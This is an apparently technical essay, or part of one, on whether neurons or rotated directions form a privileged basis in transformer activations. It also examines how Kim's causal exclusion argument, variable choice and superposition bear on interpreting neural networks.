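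Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the symmetry on a transformer they trained with a form of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. They multiplied every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream by a random rotation or its inverse. The test loss, about 3.02 before the change, moved by much less than it varies between training runs that differ only in their random seed. So the symmetry holds in practice, even with rounding errors.

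*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives a rough measure of how far LayerNorm departs from the symmetry. Oskin rotated each pair of adjacent coordinates in a trained 12-layer model by 90 degrees, which only reorders coordinates and flips signs. The best correction that treated each coordinate separately left a relative error of 0.05 with LayerNorm and 0.002 with RMSNorm. Oskin attributes the difference to LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean. A rotation that mixed all the coordinates left an error of about a third with either normalization. That doesn't count against the symmetry, because the symmetry allows whole weight matrices to change, not just a scale for each coordinate.

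### What the nonlinear function fixes

An MLP layer, by contrast, has neurons in the strict sense. They are the entries of a hidden list, which the layer computes by multiplying the residual-stream vector by W. The list is usually longer than the vector (3,072 entries versus 768 in Oskin's model). The layer then applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately and multiplies the result by V.

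We can try the same trick on the hidden list by rotating it before the nonlinear function and rotating it back afterwards. Suppose the function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the two hidden entries are (3, −1). ReLU gives (3, 0). If we first apply the rotation from the earlier example, (3, −1) becomes (1, −3), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). Rotating back gives (0.6, 0.8) instead of (3, 0), so the layer writes something different to the residual stream. No choice of V would correct this for all inputs, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, and the information it discards therefore depends on the axes.

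Some changes of basis leave the network's output unchanged. We can list the neurons in another order if we reorder the weights to match. With ReLU, we can also multiply the weights going into a neuron by any positive factor and divide the weights coming out by the same factor. A negative factor won't work, because it swaps the inputs that ReLU passes with those it sets to zero. Rescaling also fails for smoother functions such as GELU. A reordered or rescaled neuron is still recognizably the same neuron, with a different number or in different units, so the architecture does single out the axes of the hidden layer.

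*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists all these symmetries for a small transformer with ReLU and RMSNorm and adds two for attention. Each head in an attention layer compares tokens by taking the dot product of two short vectors, a query and a key. The added symmetries are renumbering the heads and rotating the queries and keys within a head together, which leaves their dot products unchanged. The architecture therefore singles out each head as a unit, but not the individual coordinates inside it.

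The architecture makes neurons a privileged basis if "neuron" means a hidden MLP unit, but not if it means any coordinate of a layer's activations, including those of the residual stream.

### Directions that survive rotation

Despite the symmetry, directions in the residual stream differ in what they do. In a trained network, each token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector u, and the token's score is the dot product of u with the final residual-stream vector x. If we rotate the network, u becomes Ru and x becomes Rx, and their dot product is unchanged. The direction that raises the score of the word "est" has different coordinates in the rotated network but has the same effect. Similarly, each hidden MLP neuron takes its input along one direction in the residual stream, given by its row of W, and this direction rotates with the rest of the network.

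These directions don't form a basis, because there are more of them than dimensions. Oskin's model has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions. Many different combinations of the directions therefore give the same vector. They are still special in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. Oskin describes the unembedding as supplying privileged directions in an otherwise arbitrary space.

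Oskin's intervention supports this. Attention computes weighted averages, across tokens, of vectors called values. In five trained models, Oskin turned these vectors by 10 degrees towards the directions that the unembedding reads, which increased the loss on average 64 times as much as random turns of the same size. For turns of 20 degrees, the ratio was 84. Without the averaging across tokens, the ratios fell to 1.05 and 1.14. Oskin's explanation is that averaging vectors that already carry predictions mixes the predictions of different positions. At 40 degrees the ratio is only 16, because any turn that large does harm. For smaller turns, the damage depends heavily on the direction, and the coordinate axes play no part in defining which directions are harmful.

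Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, argues for a single privileged direction at each step, the unembedding vector of the token the model currently predicts. In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda removed this direction and grouped the remaining directions by how much the activations varied along them between prompts. Disrupting the directions with the most variation changed the output immediately, while disrupting the next group changed it some tokens later. The low-variation remainder, which spans thousands of dimensions, was also necessary for generating text. Part of the predicted token's special status is true by definition, since the model computes the token's score from the activation's component along that direction. The direction also changes whenever the prediction does, so it cannot serve as a fixed axis for describing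 the network.

### Axes that training singles out

If nothing in the architecture favours the coordinates of the residual stream, the directions of features in a trained network should be random relative to the axes. A large activation of a feature should then be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

Tim Dettmers found, however, that a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers took values up to 20 times as large as any of the others. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of outlier in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates. At a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value, a threshold that only extreme values passed in their models.

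To avoid relying on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values in a list are much more extreme than the rest. To compute it, average the fourth powers of the deviations from the mean and divide by the square of the variance. A bell curve gives 3. A list of a hundred numbers in which one is 1 and the others are 0 gives about 98. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that the coordinates of a random direction in a space with many dimensions look like draws from a bell curve, and that sums of such draws do too. If all features lay along random directions, the entries of each activation vector should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. The actual values were far higher. After a random rotation of the same vectors they were almost exactly 3, so the extreme values belonged to the original axes. (The test works in one direction only. A kurtosis of 3 would not prove that the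 axes are ordinary.)

They ruled out LayerNorm as the cause, because models with their rotation-invariant normalization had extreme values at least as large. Others had suggested rounding. A computer loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes, so a network might do better to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed rotation between the residual stream and every layer, so that the layers computed in one basis and communicated in another. It learned just as well as the original. The residual stream now had a kurtosis of 3, but the extreme values reappeared in the basis in which the layers computed. Another model, in which every read and write had its own random rotation, also learned as well as the original, and its extreme values almost vanished.

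That left Adam, the standard training algorithm, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight separately, dividing it by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients. Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 1. Plain gradient descent changes them in the proportion 3 to 1, while Adam's first step changes both by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates as before, the gradient becomes (2.6, −1.8) and Adam's step becomes (1, −1). In the original coordinates, that step is (1.4, 0.2), which changes the network differently from a step of (1, 1). Gradient descent would have made the same change in either coordinate system.

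Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam as the cause of the special axes by elimination, but allowed that some other mechanism might be involved. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus named Adam as the cause in the title of a 2024 post. The models trained with rotations show that a transformer doesn't need these axes to learn, so they appear to be a side effect.

### Whether the same axes recur

Training might favour each network's coordinate axes without aligning them with the same features in every network. Researchers compare separately trained networks to see whether the features match.

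McCann compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small open language model with 512 residual-stream coordinates, trained with different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns a dictionary of feature directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. McCann trained one on the first model's residual stream and applied it to the others. At most layers, its reconstructions were worse than guessing the average vector. McCann then found the rotation that best mapped each other model's activations onto the first model's for the same text. After this rotation, the same autoencoder recovered 85 to 99 per cent of the activations' variance.

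So the models are similar up to rotation, at least by this measure. McCann goes further and argues that the rotations are completely random. Their average distance from the identity (the rotation that changes nothing) was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512), or 32. Their eigenvalues, which describe how far a rotation turns different planes, were also distributed as expected for random rotations.

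These two tests provide little evidence about whether the axes match. If the second model had exactly the same coordinates as the first but in a randomly shuffled order, the distance would still be about √1022, or 31.97, because a random shuffle of 512 items leaves one of them in place on average. The eigenvalues of a large random shuffle are also spread almost evenly. The relevant number is the distance to the nearest shuffle, which would be zero if the axes matched. McCann found 29.6, and attributes the small reduction from 32 to choosing the best of a vast number of shuffles. That distance implies an average cosine of about 0.14 between an axis and its partner, where a perfect match would give 1. This is strong evidence against any general correspondence between the axes, but it doesn't exclude a slight one.

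Another of McCann's results is harder to reconcile with this picture. McCann trained separate autoencoders on different models and found closely matching directions in their dictionaries, with an average cosine above 0.9 at the middle layers, before any rotation. Unrelated directions in 512 dimensions should rarely match that closely, even if each can choose its best match from thousands. McCann concludes that the directions an autoencoder uses to rebuild activations agree across models, while those it uses to read them do not. But both sets of directions lie in the same space, so a rotation of that space should move both. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random values and kept some trace of them. Until somebody explains the match, the claim of complete randomness deserves some caution.

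Oskin's findings agree with McCann's main result. When Oskin aligned two models by their unembeddings, the directions one model used for concepts in its earlier layers were about 90 degrees from the other's, as one would expect of unrelated directions.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for a slight correspondence. They recorded the residual stream of 12 models from six families while the models processed 627 sentences. For each coordinate in one model, they found the coordinate in another whose activations correlated with it most strongly, and then measured the correlation again on sentences they had held back. Next they rotated one model's recorded activations at random and repeated the procedure. If the axes were arbitrary, rotation should make no difference.

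With Pythia-160m as the reference model, randomly rotating the axes lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons, and the difference of 0.021 had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. More than nine-tenths of the correlation remains after a random rotation, no doubt partly because each coordinate is matched with the best of hundreds of candidates.

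The original axes also matched things outside the models slightly better than randomly rotated axes did. De Varda and colleagues compared single coordinates with the activity of small regions in the brains of people reading the same sentences, and a random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. For linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word's meaning is, it lowered the correlation by between 0.018 and 0.054, depending on the task. But when the researchers searched for the best rotation, its axes beat the original ones in every model and on every task. A single rotation per layer worked about as well across all 16 linguistic tasks as a separate rotation for each. So the coordinate axes are only partially privileged, since most of what the residual stream represents about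 these properties lies off them, although slightly less than chance would predict.

De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear formulas for predicting each property from the activations. These formulas put more weight on a few coordinates in the original basis than in rotated bases. The researchers take this to mean that the model reads the properties from a small set of coordinates. This is a further inference, because they fitted the formulas themselves rather than deriving them from the model's later layers.

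These results are compatible with McCann's measurements. Both studies measured the residual stream, and one of the analyses by de Varda and colleagues includes Pythia-70m, the model that McCann used. That analysis compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds, in five sizes, at 29 points during training. The advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not distinguishable from zero, and rose to 0.014 by the end. McCann's tests could detect axes that match well, but an advantage this small would be almost undetectable in them. The results do conflict with McCann's conclusion that the bases are uniformly random. The more sensitive test, which found that they are very slightly non-random, is better evidence on that point.

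### Why hidden neurons should match

There is a theoretical reason to expect more agreement inside MLP layers. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that, under certain conditions, two networks whose layers are weakly similar must also be strongly similar. Layers are weakly similar if one network's activations are a linear function of the other's, such as a rotation, plus a constant. They are strongly similar if their neurons match one to one after reordering and, for ReLU, rescaling.

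The proof for ReLU depends on the bend in the function at zero. As a neuron's input passes through zero, its output changes from flat to rising, which puts a bend in what the next layer receives. Suppose that two networks are weakly similar before and after a layer of ReLU neurons. A linear function can stretch or tilt a bend but can't create or remove one, so the outputs of the two layers must bend at the same inputs. Each layer's output bends wherever the input to one of its neurons is zero, so each neuron must have a partner in the other network whose input is zero in exactly the same cases. Two linear readings that are zero in the same cases are multiples of each other, so the neurons match.

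The argument covers only neurons that the task uses. To count as used, a ReLU neuron must have an input that is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and the next layer must give its output some weight. Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty for a layer as the smallest number of used neurons with which a network can solve it to a given standard. If the task requires 80 of a layer's 100 neurons, at least 80 of the 100 must have partners. Another theorem extends the matching backwards from the last layer if the networks contain no redundant units and training doesn't lead them into certain exceptional arrangements. Yamins and Nayebi ran no new experiments, and they leave open how well real networks meet these conditions.

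For transformers, they find that the argument applies to the MLP neurons and, in a modified form, to the attention heads, but not to the residual stream. The rotation symmetry would lead us to expect this, because the residual stream has no nonlinearity of its own. They suggest that this also explains why Chaitanya Kapoor and colleagues, who looked in the residual stream, found no privileged axes in transformers trained on images.

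The slight preference that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream is consistent with this. The theory gives no reason for residual-stream axes to match, but it allows them to. De Varda and colleagues suggest that they might match because Adam separately adjusts each weight through which an MLP neuron writes to a residual-stream coordinate. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, and those neurons have partners in other networks, the coordinate may also partly resemble one in those networks. Nobody has tested this yet.

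For MLP neurons themselves, De Varda and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence. Aryaman Arora and others (2026) traced how language models produce their outputs through individual MLP neurons, and the resulting circuits had no more parts than circuits built from sparse autoencoder features. This favours neurons as units of explanation, though a small circuit doesn't show that each neuron in it stands for one thing. De Varda and colleagues also cite a study by Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues (2026) of vision and hearing networks and of the brain's sensory areas. The original axes were privileged there too, and came much closer to the best possible rotation than those of language models do. This may be partly because convolutional vision networks have no transformer-style residual stream running alongside their neurons unless their designers add one. De Varda and colleagues propose instead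 that language makes a network reuse the same activations for many purposes. Comparing MLP neurons with MLP neurons by the same method would help to decide between these explanations.

### Which kind of privilege bears on causes

Privilege by training statistics has little to do with what causes what when a finished network runs. We can rotate the weights of the model with extreme values and get a model without them that gives the same outputs for every text, so whatever produced the French word in the first model did not depend on which coordinates were large. (Rounding is an exception in principle, and it becomes important when engineers store the numbers with very few digits.) The vector containing the extreme values may well affect the output, but its alignment with an axis is irrelevant, because the rotation removes that alignment while preserving the vector's length and its direction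 relative to the weights. The statistics help answer a different causal question, how the network came to be arranged as it is, and Adam is a plausible part of that answer.

Whether a neuron recurs across networks doesn't determine what it causes either, at least on a single run. A French neuron with no counterpart in any other model can still be what makes its own model continue in French, just as the rare heart on the right side of the chest still pumps blood. Recurrence matters for generalizing, because a law about French neurons is of little use if only one network has them. The study by de Varda and colleagues also couldn't have shown that particular axes have effects, because the researchers rotated only their recordings, after the models had run.

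Privilege by architecture concerns the rule by which one state leads to the next. Suppose that two hidden ReLU neurons have inputs of 3 and −1. Raising the first input by 1 raises the first output by 1, whatever the second input is. The effect of changing one neuron's input depends only on that neuron's own state. Moving the inputs by 1 along the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead takes them to 3.6 and −0.2. The outputs go from (3, 0) to (3.6, 0), so only the first output changes. If the inputs had been 3 and 1, the same move would have changed both outputs. The effect of a step along a slanted direction therefore depends on where each neuron's input is relative to zero, and the reading along that direction alone isn't enough to predict it. At this point in the calculation, the neurons are separate parts in a way that rotated directions are not.

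The neurons are separate for only one operation. The layer then multiplies their outputs by V and adds the product to the residual stream, and that step can be described equally well in any basis.

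## Rotated directions and an exclusion argument that runs both ways

The exclusion argument works only if one description is the lower level. But wherever a network only multiplies by weights and adds, neurons and rotated directions are equally good candidates for that level. A layer with two neurons is enough to show the problem.

### Two descriptions of one layer

Let the neurons be at n1 = 3 and n2 = 1, and let the next step add them, so that the output is 4. Now define two new coordinates:

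f1 = (n1 + n2)/√2

f2 = (n1 − n2)/√2

At (3, 1), f1 is about 2.83 and f2 is about 1.41. They are readings along two perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Suppose that each direction represents some property of the text, so that f1 and f2 measure features. (Strictly, this change of basis turns the axes and also reverses one of them, which makes no difference here.)

Formulas of the same form recover the neurons from the features, with n1 = (f1 + f2)/√2 and n2 = (f1 − f2)/√2, so each pair of values determines the other. Both descriptions are also closed, since the output can be computed from the neurons alone as n1 + n2 or from the features alone as √2 × f1. Both formulas give 4.

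We can now run the exclusion argument with the neurons as the lower level. The neurons' being at (3, 1) is sufficient for the output of 4, and the features' being at (2.83, 1.41) supervenes on that neuron state. If these are two properties, and they don't overdetermine the output, the features don't cause it. The same argument works with the roles exchanged, and then the neurons don't cause the output. Since each description supervenes on the other, List and Menzies's wording of Kim's principle makes each exclude the other. Neither would then cause the output, which contradicts the argument's starting assumption that one of them does.

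Overdetermination doesn't avoid the exclusion argument. The two-part test for it is whether the output would still have occurred if either cause had occurred without the other. Here neither the neurons nor the features can occur without the other, so both parts are vacuously true, and the test read literally would count them as overdetermining the output. A sensible version of the test has to require that each cause could have occurred alone, as each shot from a firing squad could have.

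There are also more than two candidates. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives Cartesian and polar coordinates as an example of variables related mathematically rather than causally. In polar coordinates, the layer is 3.16 from the origin at an angle of about 18 degrees, and these two numbers also determine the output. Any reversible recoding of the two activations, however contrived, gives another closed description that could play either part in the argument.

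### Changing one variable at a time

Experiments that change one variable at a time don't identify the real cause, because changing one variable in either basis changes both variables in the other. Suppose for now that activations can be negative, as they can in the residual stream. If we set f1 to 0 and hold f2 at 1.41, the neurons go from (3, 1) to (1, −1). If we instead set n1 to 0 and hold n2 at 1, the features go from (2.83, 1.41) to (0.71, −0.71).

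Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, describes the same symmetry with two particles on a line. He represents them first by their positions, p1 and p2, and then by the mixtures C = 2p1 + p2 and D = p1 + 2p2. With the particles at 2 and 3, C is 7 and D is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 and leaving the second alone changes C to 3 and D to 6. If instead C is 1 and D is 3, the particles are at −1/3 and 5/3, and setting C to 0 while leaving D alone moves them to −1 and 2. So whether an action manipulates a single variable depends on which variables we use to describe the system.

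Spirtes grants that moving one particle seems more truly local than changing C. To change C alone, one would have to adjust the first particle according to the second one's position at that same instant. Because the particles are in different places, no reliable mechanism could do that without a faster-than-light signal. But he doesn't think this makes the positions the right variables for causal inference in general. A lucky manipulation has the same effects as a planned one, and many variables that scientists study, such as GDP and inflation, don't occupy separate places.

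Distance matters even less in a network. A program can pause the computation between two layers, read both activations and set f1 to 0 as reliably as n1. Setting f1 takes a little more arithmetic, but the computation can stay paused for as long as that takes.

### One direction against a whole basis

The symmetry holds between whole bases, but not between the neurons and a single direction. The neuron activations determine f1, but different activations can give the same f1, as (3, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 4) all give 2.83. The exclusion argument requires this one-way dependence, so the neurons seem to exclude the feature after all.

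The same is true, however, of a single neuron relative to the rotated basis. The two feature readings determine n1, but n1 = 3 is compatible with readings of (2.83, 1.41), (4.24, 0) or (2.12, 2.12). (Having its first neuron at 3 is a property of the whole layer, as are the feature readings.) Someone who concludes that a feature is idle by comparing it with all the neurons could conclude the same of a neuron by comparing it with all the features.

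Single directions also make it unclear what an intervention is, a problem that the literature usually illustrates with cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), they put patients on diets that raised or lowered the total, and some experiments found that higher cholesterol increased heart disease while others found the opposite. The current view is that LDL cholesterol promotes heart disease and HDL cholesterol protects against it. A diet that raises either kind raises the total, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't specify an intervention with a definite effect. *Well-defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes total cholesterol as unsuitable as a cause in such a study.

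f1 is also a total, apart from the factor √2. Setting it to 0 could mean moving the layer to (1, −1), (0, 0) or (3, −3). If the output is n1 + n2, it is 0 in each case, so the ambiguity is harmless. If the output were n1 − n2, it would be 2, 0 or 6, and f1 would be as poor a cause as total cholesterol. Whether a single direction makes a usable cause therefore depends on the effect.

Setting n1 to 0 is ambiguous in the same way. If n2 stays the same, the layer goes to (0, 1) and the sum is 1. If f1 stays the same, the layer goes to (0, 4) and the sum is 4. If f2 stays the same, the layer goes to (0, −2) and the sum is −2. People rarely notice this ambiguity because they assume the other neurons stay the same.

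A similar convention for f1 is to hold the perpendicular reading fixed. But what counts as perpendicular can depend on arbitrary units. If a ReLU comes next, we can double the first coordinate and halve its weight after the ReLU without affecting the output. The layer is then at (6, 1), and the quantity that used to be n1 + n2 is half the first number plus the second. Setting this quantity to 0 while holding the reading perpendicular to it gives (4.4, −2.2), which is (2.2, −2.2) in the old units, not (1, −1). Spirtes also has an example for which no convention is available. Let C be 1 when two switches, A and B, differ and 0 when they match. We can change C by flipping B while holding A or by flipping A while holding B, and neither way is more natural.

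### A model that contains both

A standard causal model consists of variables and equations, and lets us set any combination of variables to any values. It therefore can't contain both the neurons and the features. Beckers and colleagues point out that nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and their total to 180. They extend the standard model with constraints, which specify which combinations of values are possible. A constraint is not a causal equation, and a variable whose value follows from the constraints needs no equation of its own.

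In one of their examples, outside factors set the temperature at 35 degrees Celsius, a constraint sets the Fahrenheit value to 95, and a patient gets heatstroke at 40 degrees Celsius or above. Setting Fahrenheit to 104 doesn't give the patient heatstroke in the model, because the equation for Celsius still fixes it at 35, and the temperature can't be both 35 degrees Celsius and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Beckers and colleagues therefore define an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation. If we disconnect Celsius and set Fahrenheit to 104, the constraint makes Celsius 40, and the patient has heatstroke.

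To apply this to the layer, suppose the earlier layers set n1 to 3 and n2 to 1, and constraints determine f1 and f2. We can't set f1 to 0 without disconnecting at least one neuron. Disconnecting only the first changes the layer to (−1, 1), and disconnecting only the second changes it to (3, −3). If we disconnect both and hold f2 at 1.41, the layer changes to (1, −1). So we have to specify which change we mean, but this doesn't give the neurons priority over the features. We could instead have written equations for f1 and f2 and let the constraints determine n1 and n2. Setting a neuron would then require disconnecting a feature.

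The two bases can differ in a real way if the activations have just come out of a ReLU, because neither activation can then be negative. Each neuron can still take any value from 0 upwards, whatever the other's value, but the size of f2 can never exceed f1. So we can't set f1 to 0 while holding f2 at 1.41, even with everything disconnected. Being able to vary the neurons independently is a reason to prefer them when planning experiments. But it doesn't give the exclusion argument the lower level it needs, because the neuron values still determine the feature values, and vice versa.

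### One state, two lists

The simplest reply to the two-way argument is that (3, 1) and (2.83, 1.41) are the same state in two notations. The distinctness premise is then false, and there are no rival causes. Spirtes leaves open whether a pair such as height plus weight and height minus weight is an odd way of talking about height and weight, or two odd properties in their own right. For whole bases, the first answer seems right, because any fact stated in one basis can be translated into the other.

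The reply has a problem with single coordinates. Let S be the layer's single state. S determines both that n1 is 3 and that f1 is 2.83, but these are distinct properties, and neither determines S. Under Kim's stronger principle, an effect with a sufficient cause at a given time has no other cause at that time. Both properties are therefore excluded, and only the whole vector causes anything. This position is consistent but severe, because it means the first neuron was not a cause of the output, even though it contributed 3 to the output of 4.

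A defender of the principle could exempt the components of a sufficient cause, since a part of a cause isn't a rival to the whole. But n1 is a component of S when we write S as a list of neurons, and f1 is a component when we write S as a list of features. The exemption therefore covers every direction, unless there is a reason to count only neurons as components.

Another objection is that the two lists may express different properties even though neither can vary without the other. A closed figure with straight sides has three angles exactly when it has three sides, but having three angles and having three sides may still be different properties. A machine could sort figures by counting their corners without detecting their sides. Similarly, a later step in the network that treats each neuron separately might be sensitive to the layer's state as a list of neuron activations.

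### Giving up the exclusion principle

Another reply is that the neurons and the features are both sufficient causes of the output, and the exclusion principle is false. Miao regards the aversion to giving one variable two separately sufficient functions as intuitive but unjustified. Miao suggests that it arises because such models are harder to think about and because the two functions might be incompatible. For instance, no real numbers satisfy both Y = X² and Y = −Z² − 1, because the first makes Y at least 0 and the second makes it at most −1. This can't happen in the layer, where √2 × f1 is n1 + n2 rewritten and so always gives the same value.

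If the exclusion principle is false, though, the original argument that the French feature is idle fails along with the two-way version. Nonreductive physicalists will not mind this, but they have to accept a great many causes, because the layer's distance and angle are also jointly sufficient for the output, and so is every other reversible recoding. They need a standard other than sufficiency to explain why some of these descriptions are better than others.

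Kim's defenders might restrict the exclusion principle to cases of one-way dependence. That removes the contradiction, since neither basis depends one way on the other. But the restricted principle doesn't determine which basis does the causing, and it still excludes f1 because of the neurons and n1 because of the features.

### Adding a ReLU

The sum n1 + n2 treats the two bases alike because it is linear, but most networks are nonlinear. Suppose the next step applies ReLU to each neuron before adding, so that the output is ReLU(n1) + ReLU(n2). At (3, 1) the output is still 4, but the two bases now behave differently when we intervene.

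| Change to the layer | Neurons | Features | Plain sum | Sum after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (2.83, 1.41) | 4 | 4 |
| f1 set to 0, f2 held | (1, −1) | (0, 1.41) | 0 | 1 |
| f2 set to 0, f1 held | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| n1 set to 0, n2 held | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 1 |
| n2 set to 0, n1 held | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | 3 | 3 |
| Both set to 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

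With the plain sum, f1 accounts for the whole output and f2 for none of it. With ReLU, removing f1 lowers the output by only 3 and removing f2 doesn't lower it at all, yet removing both lowers it by 4. The features' separate effects no longer add up to their joint effect, because f2 keeps the first neuron positive when f1 is gone. The neurons' effects do add up, since removing the first lowers the output by 3, removing the second by 1 and removing both by 4. This is a reason to count the neurons as the components of the state.

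But the nonlinearity doesn't supply what the exclusion argument lacked. The features still fix the output, by a longer formula:

ReLU((f1 + f2)/√2) + ReLU((f1 − f2)/√2)

The values in each basis still determine the values in the other, so the exclusion argument can still be used to exclude either one. The neurons have an advantage only under a different criterion, whether variables make separate contributions. A defender of exclusion would have to argue that only variables with separate contributions can be causes, and nothing in the original argument supports that.

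The test also depends on interventions large enough to push a neuron below zero. While both neurons stay positive, ReLU has no effect and the output is √2 × f1. If we gradually lower f1 from 2.83 and hold f2 fixed, the two networks give identical outputs until f1 reaches 1.41, where the second neuron reaches 0. In the actual run, ReLU left the neurons' values of 3 and 1 unchanged. Breaking the tie this way therefore relies on what would have happened in other circumstances, which fits a difference-making view of causation better than Kim's.

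A nonlinearity favours whichever coordinates it acts on, and these need not be the neurons. If the next step were ReLU(f1) + ReLU(f2), the output at (3, 1) would be 4.24. Removing the first neuron would lower it by 3.54, removing the second would leave it unchanged, and removing both would lower it by 4.24. This time the neurons' separate effects, rather than the directions', don't add up to their joint effect.

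Paul Smolensky compared descriptions by units with descriptions by patterns of activity across units long before the current work on feature directions. His chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), a collection on neural-network models of the mind, treats the two as equivalent in linear networks and the pattern-level description as only approximate in nonlinear ones. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) makes this contrast part of a theory of cognition. In this theory, a concept corresponds to a pattern over many units, and the activity of a single unit is a "subsymbol". Numerical laws govern the units, but a person's performance typically deviates from any hard rules stated over concepts.

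The longer formula for the two-neuron layer is exact, so describing the layer in terms of patterns loses no accuracy. The simple law that the output is √2 × f1 is only approximate. It is correct at (3, 1), but at (1, −1) it gives 0 when the output is 1. A pattern-level description becomes inexact if it keeps the simple laws of the linear case or leaves out some of the patterns.

*Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) separates the levels more finely. It places a level of vectors between symbols and neurons. The neural level then adds a "neural basis", a set of axes that turns each vector into a list of activations. Smolensky also holds that the network's computations operate only below the level of meaning, on neurons that mean nothing individually, which resembles the conclusion of an exclusion argument against features. Yet he defines one of his main models, the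 linear associator, at the level of vectors, as a linear map from one space to another, before introducing any neural basis. That definition does not single out neurons, rather than patterns, as the things the network computes with.

### Whether there are right variables

Philosophers of science call the general difficulty the problem of variable choice. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends Spirtes's result to linear structural equation models in general and takes it to suggest that there is no correct set of causal variables. His title alludes to Nelson Goodman's invented colour words. A thing is "grue" if it is first examined before a certain date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with these artificial-seeming words could define "green" and "blue" in terms of "grue", "bleen" and a date.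 Eberhardt then asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler causal systems, can help to select one set of variables. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes instead that some choices are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for making them.

Statistical independence separates good variables from bad ones in Spirtes's example, but it doesn't reliably do so for rotations. In the example, the two positions are independent across a population of particle pairs, and each follows a bell curve with a variance of 1. The mixtures C and D then have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other and they have no hidden common cause. Standard methods of causal inference assume that this doesn't happen, so the correlation is a sign that C and D are a bad choice. Unlike a rotation, though, Spirtes's mixtures stretch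 the plane. Two independent bell-curve variables with equal variances remain independent after any rotation, so testing for independence can't distinguish n1 and n2 from f1 and f2 if they are distributed this way. It could do so for other distributions, but neurons in one layer share inputs from earlier layers, so even the right variables would probably be correlated.

Availability is another possible ground for choosing variables. *A model-based approach to the problem of variable choice* defends choosing them according to the measurements, data and modelling techniques that scientists have. This makes sense in medicine, where LDL is hard to measure directly. In a neural network, every activation is available and the value along any direction can be computed with one line of arithmetic, so the limits that guide the choice elsewhere are mostly absent.

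One basis can be simpler than the other, but which one is simpler varies from case to case. Spirtes shows that if A causes B and we redescribe the pair using mixtures such as C and D, each mixture depends on the other, so a single arrow becomes a loop. The features are simpler for the plain sum, because f1 alone gives the output, but the neurons are simpler for the sum after ReLU, because each makes its own contribution. A residual stream feeds thousands of hidden neurons, each along a different direction, so the simplest variables for predicting one neuron's response are usually not the simplest for predicting another's.

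## Superposition, where features outnumber neurons

In the two-neuron layer, the neurons and the rotated features could exclude each other because there were two of each, and either pair of values determined the other. In superposition there are more features than neurons. This difference in number doesn't settle which is the lower level, because people use "feature" both for something the neuron values depend on and for something that depends on the neuron values.

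### Three directions in a plane

Superposition is easy to confuse with rotation because both produce neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that rotating two perpendicular feature directions leaves them perpendicular. The plane therefore still holds only two features. In superposition, some of the directions overlap, and no rotation can make them all perpendicular.

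Take three directions 120 degrees apart:

d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−1/2, √3/2)

d3 = (−1/2, −√3/2)

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats an activation vector as a sum in which each active feature contributes its direction multiplied by a coefficient. The coefficients (1, 0, 0) put the layer at (1, 0), and (1, 1, 0) put it at (1/2, √3/2). The coefficients (0, 0, 0) put it at (0, 0), and so do (1, 1, 1), because the three directions cancel. The layer is therefore in the same state whether all three features are fully active or none are, and no later part of the network can respond differently to the two cases.

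The same thing happens everywhere in the plane, since adding an equal amount to all three coefficients never moves the vector. Rotations never lose information in this way, and Elhage and colleagues use this difference to define superposition. A representation is in superposition if the matrix of dot products between its feature directions, including each with itself, has no inverse. Here the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else. Each row adds up to zero, so the matrix turns (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 0) and cannot be inverted.

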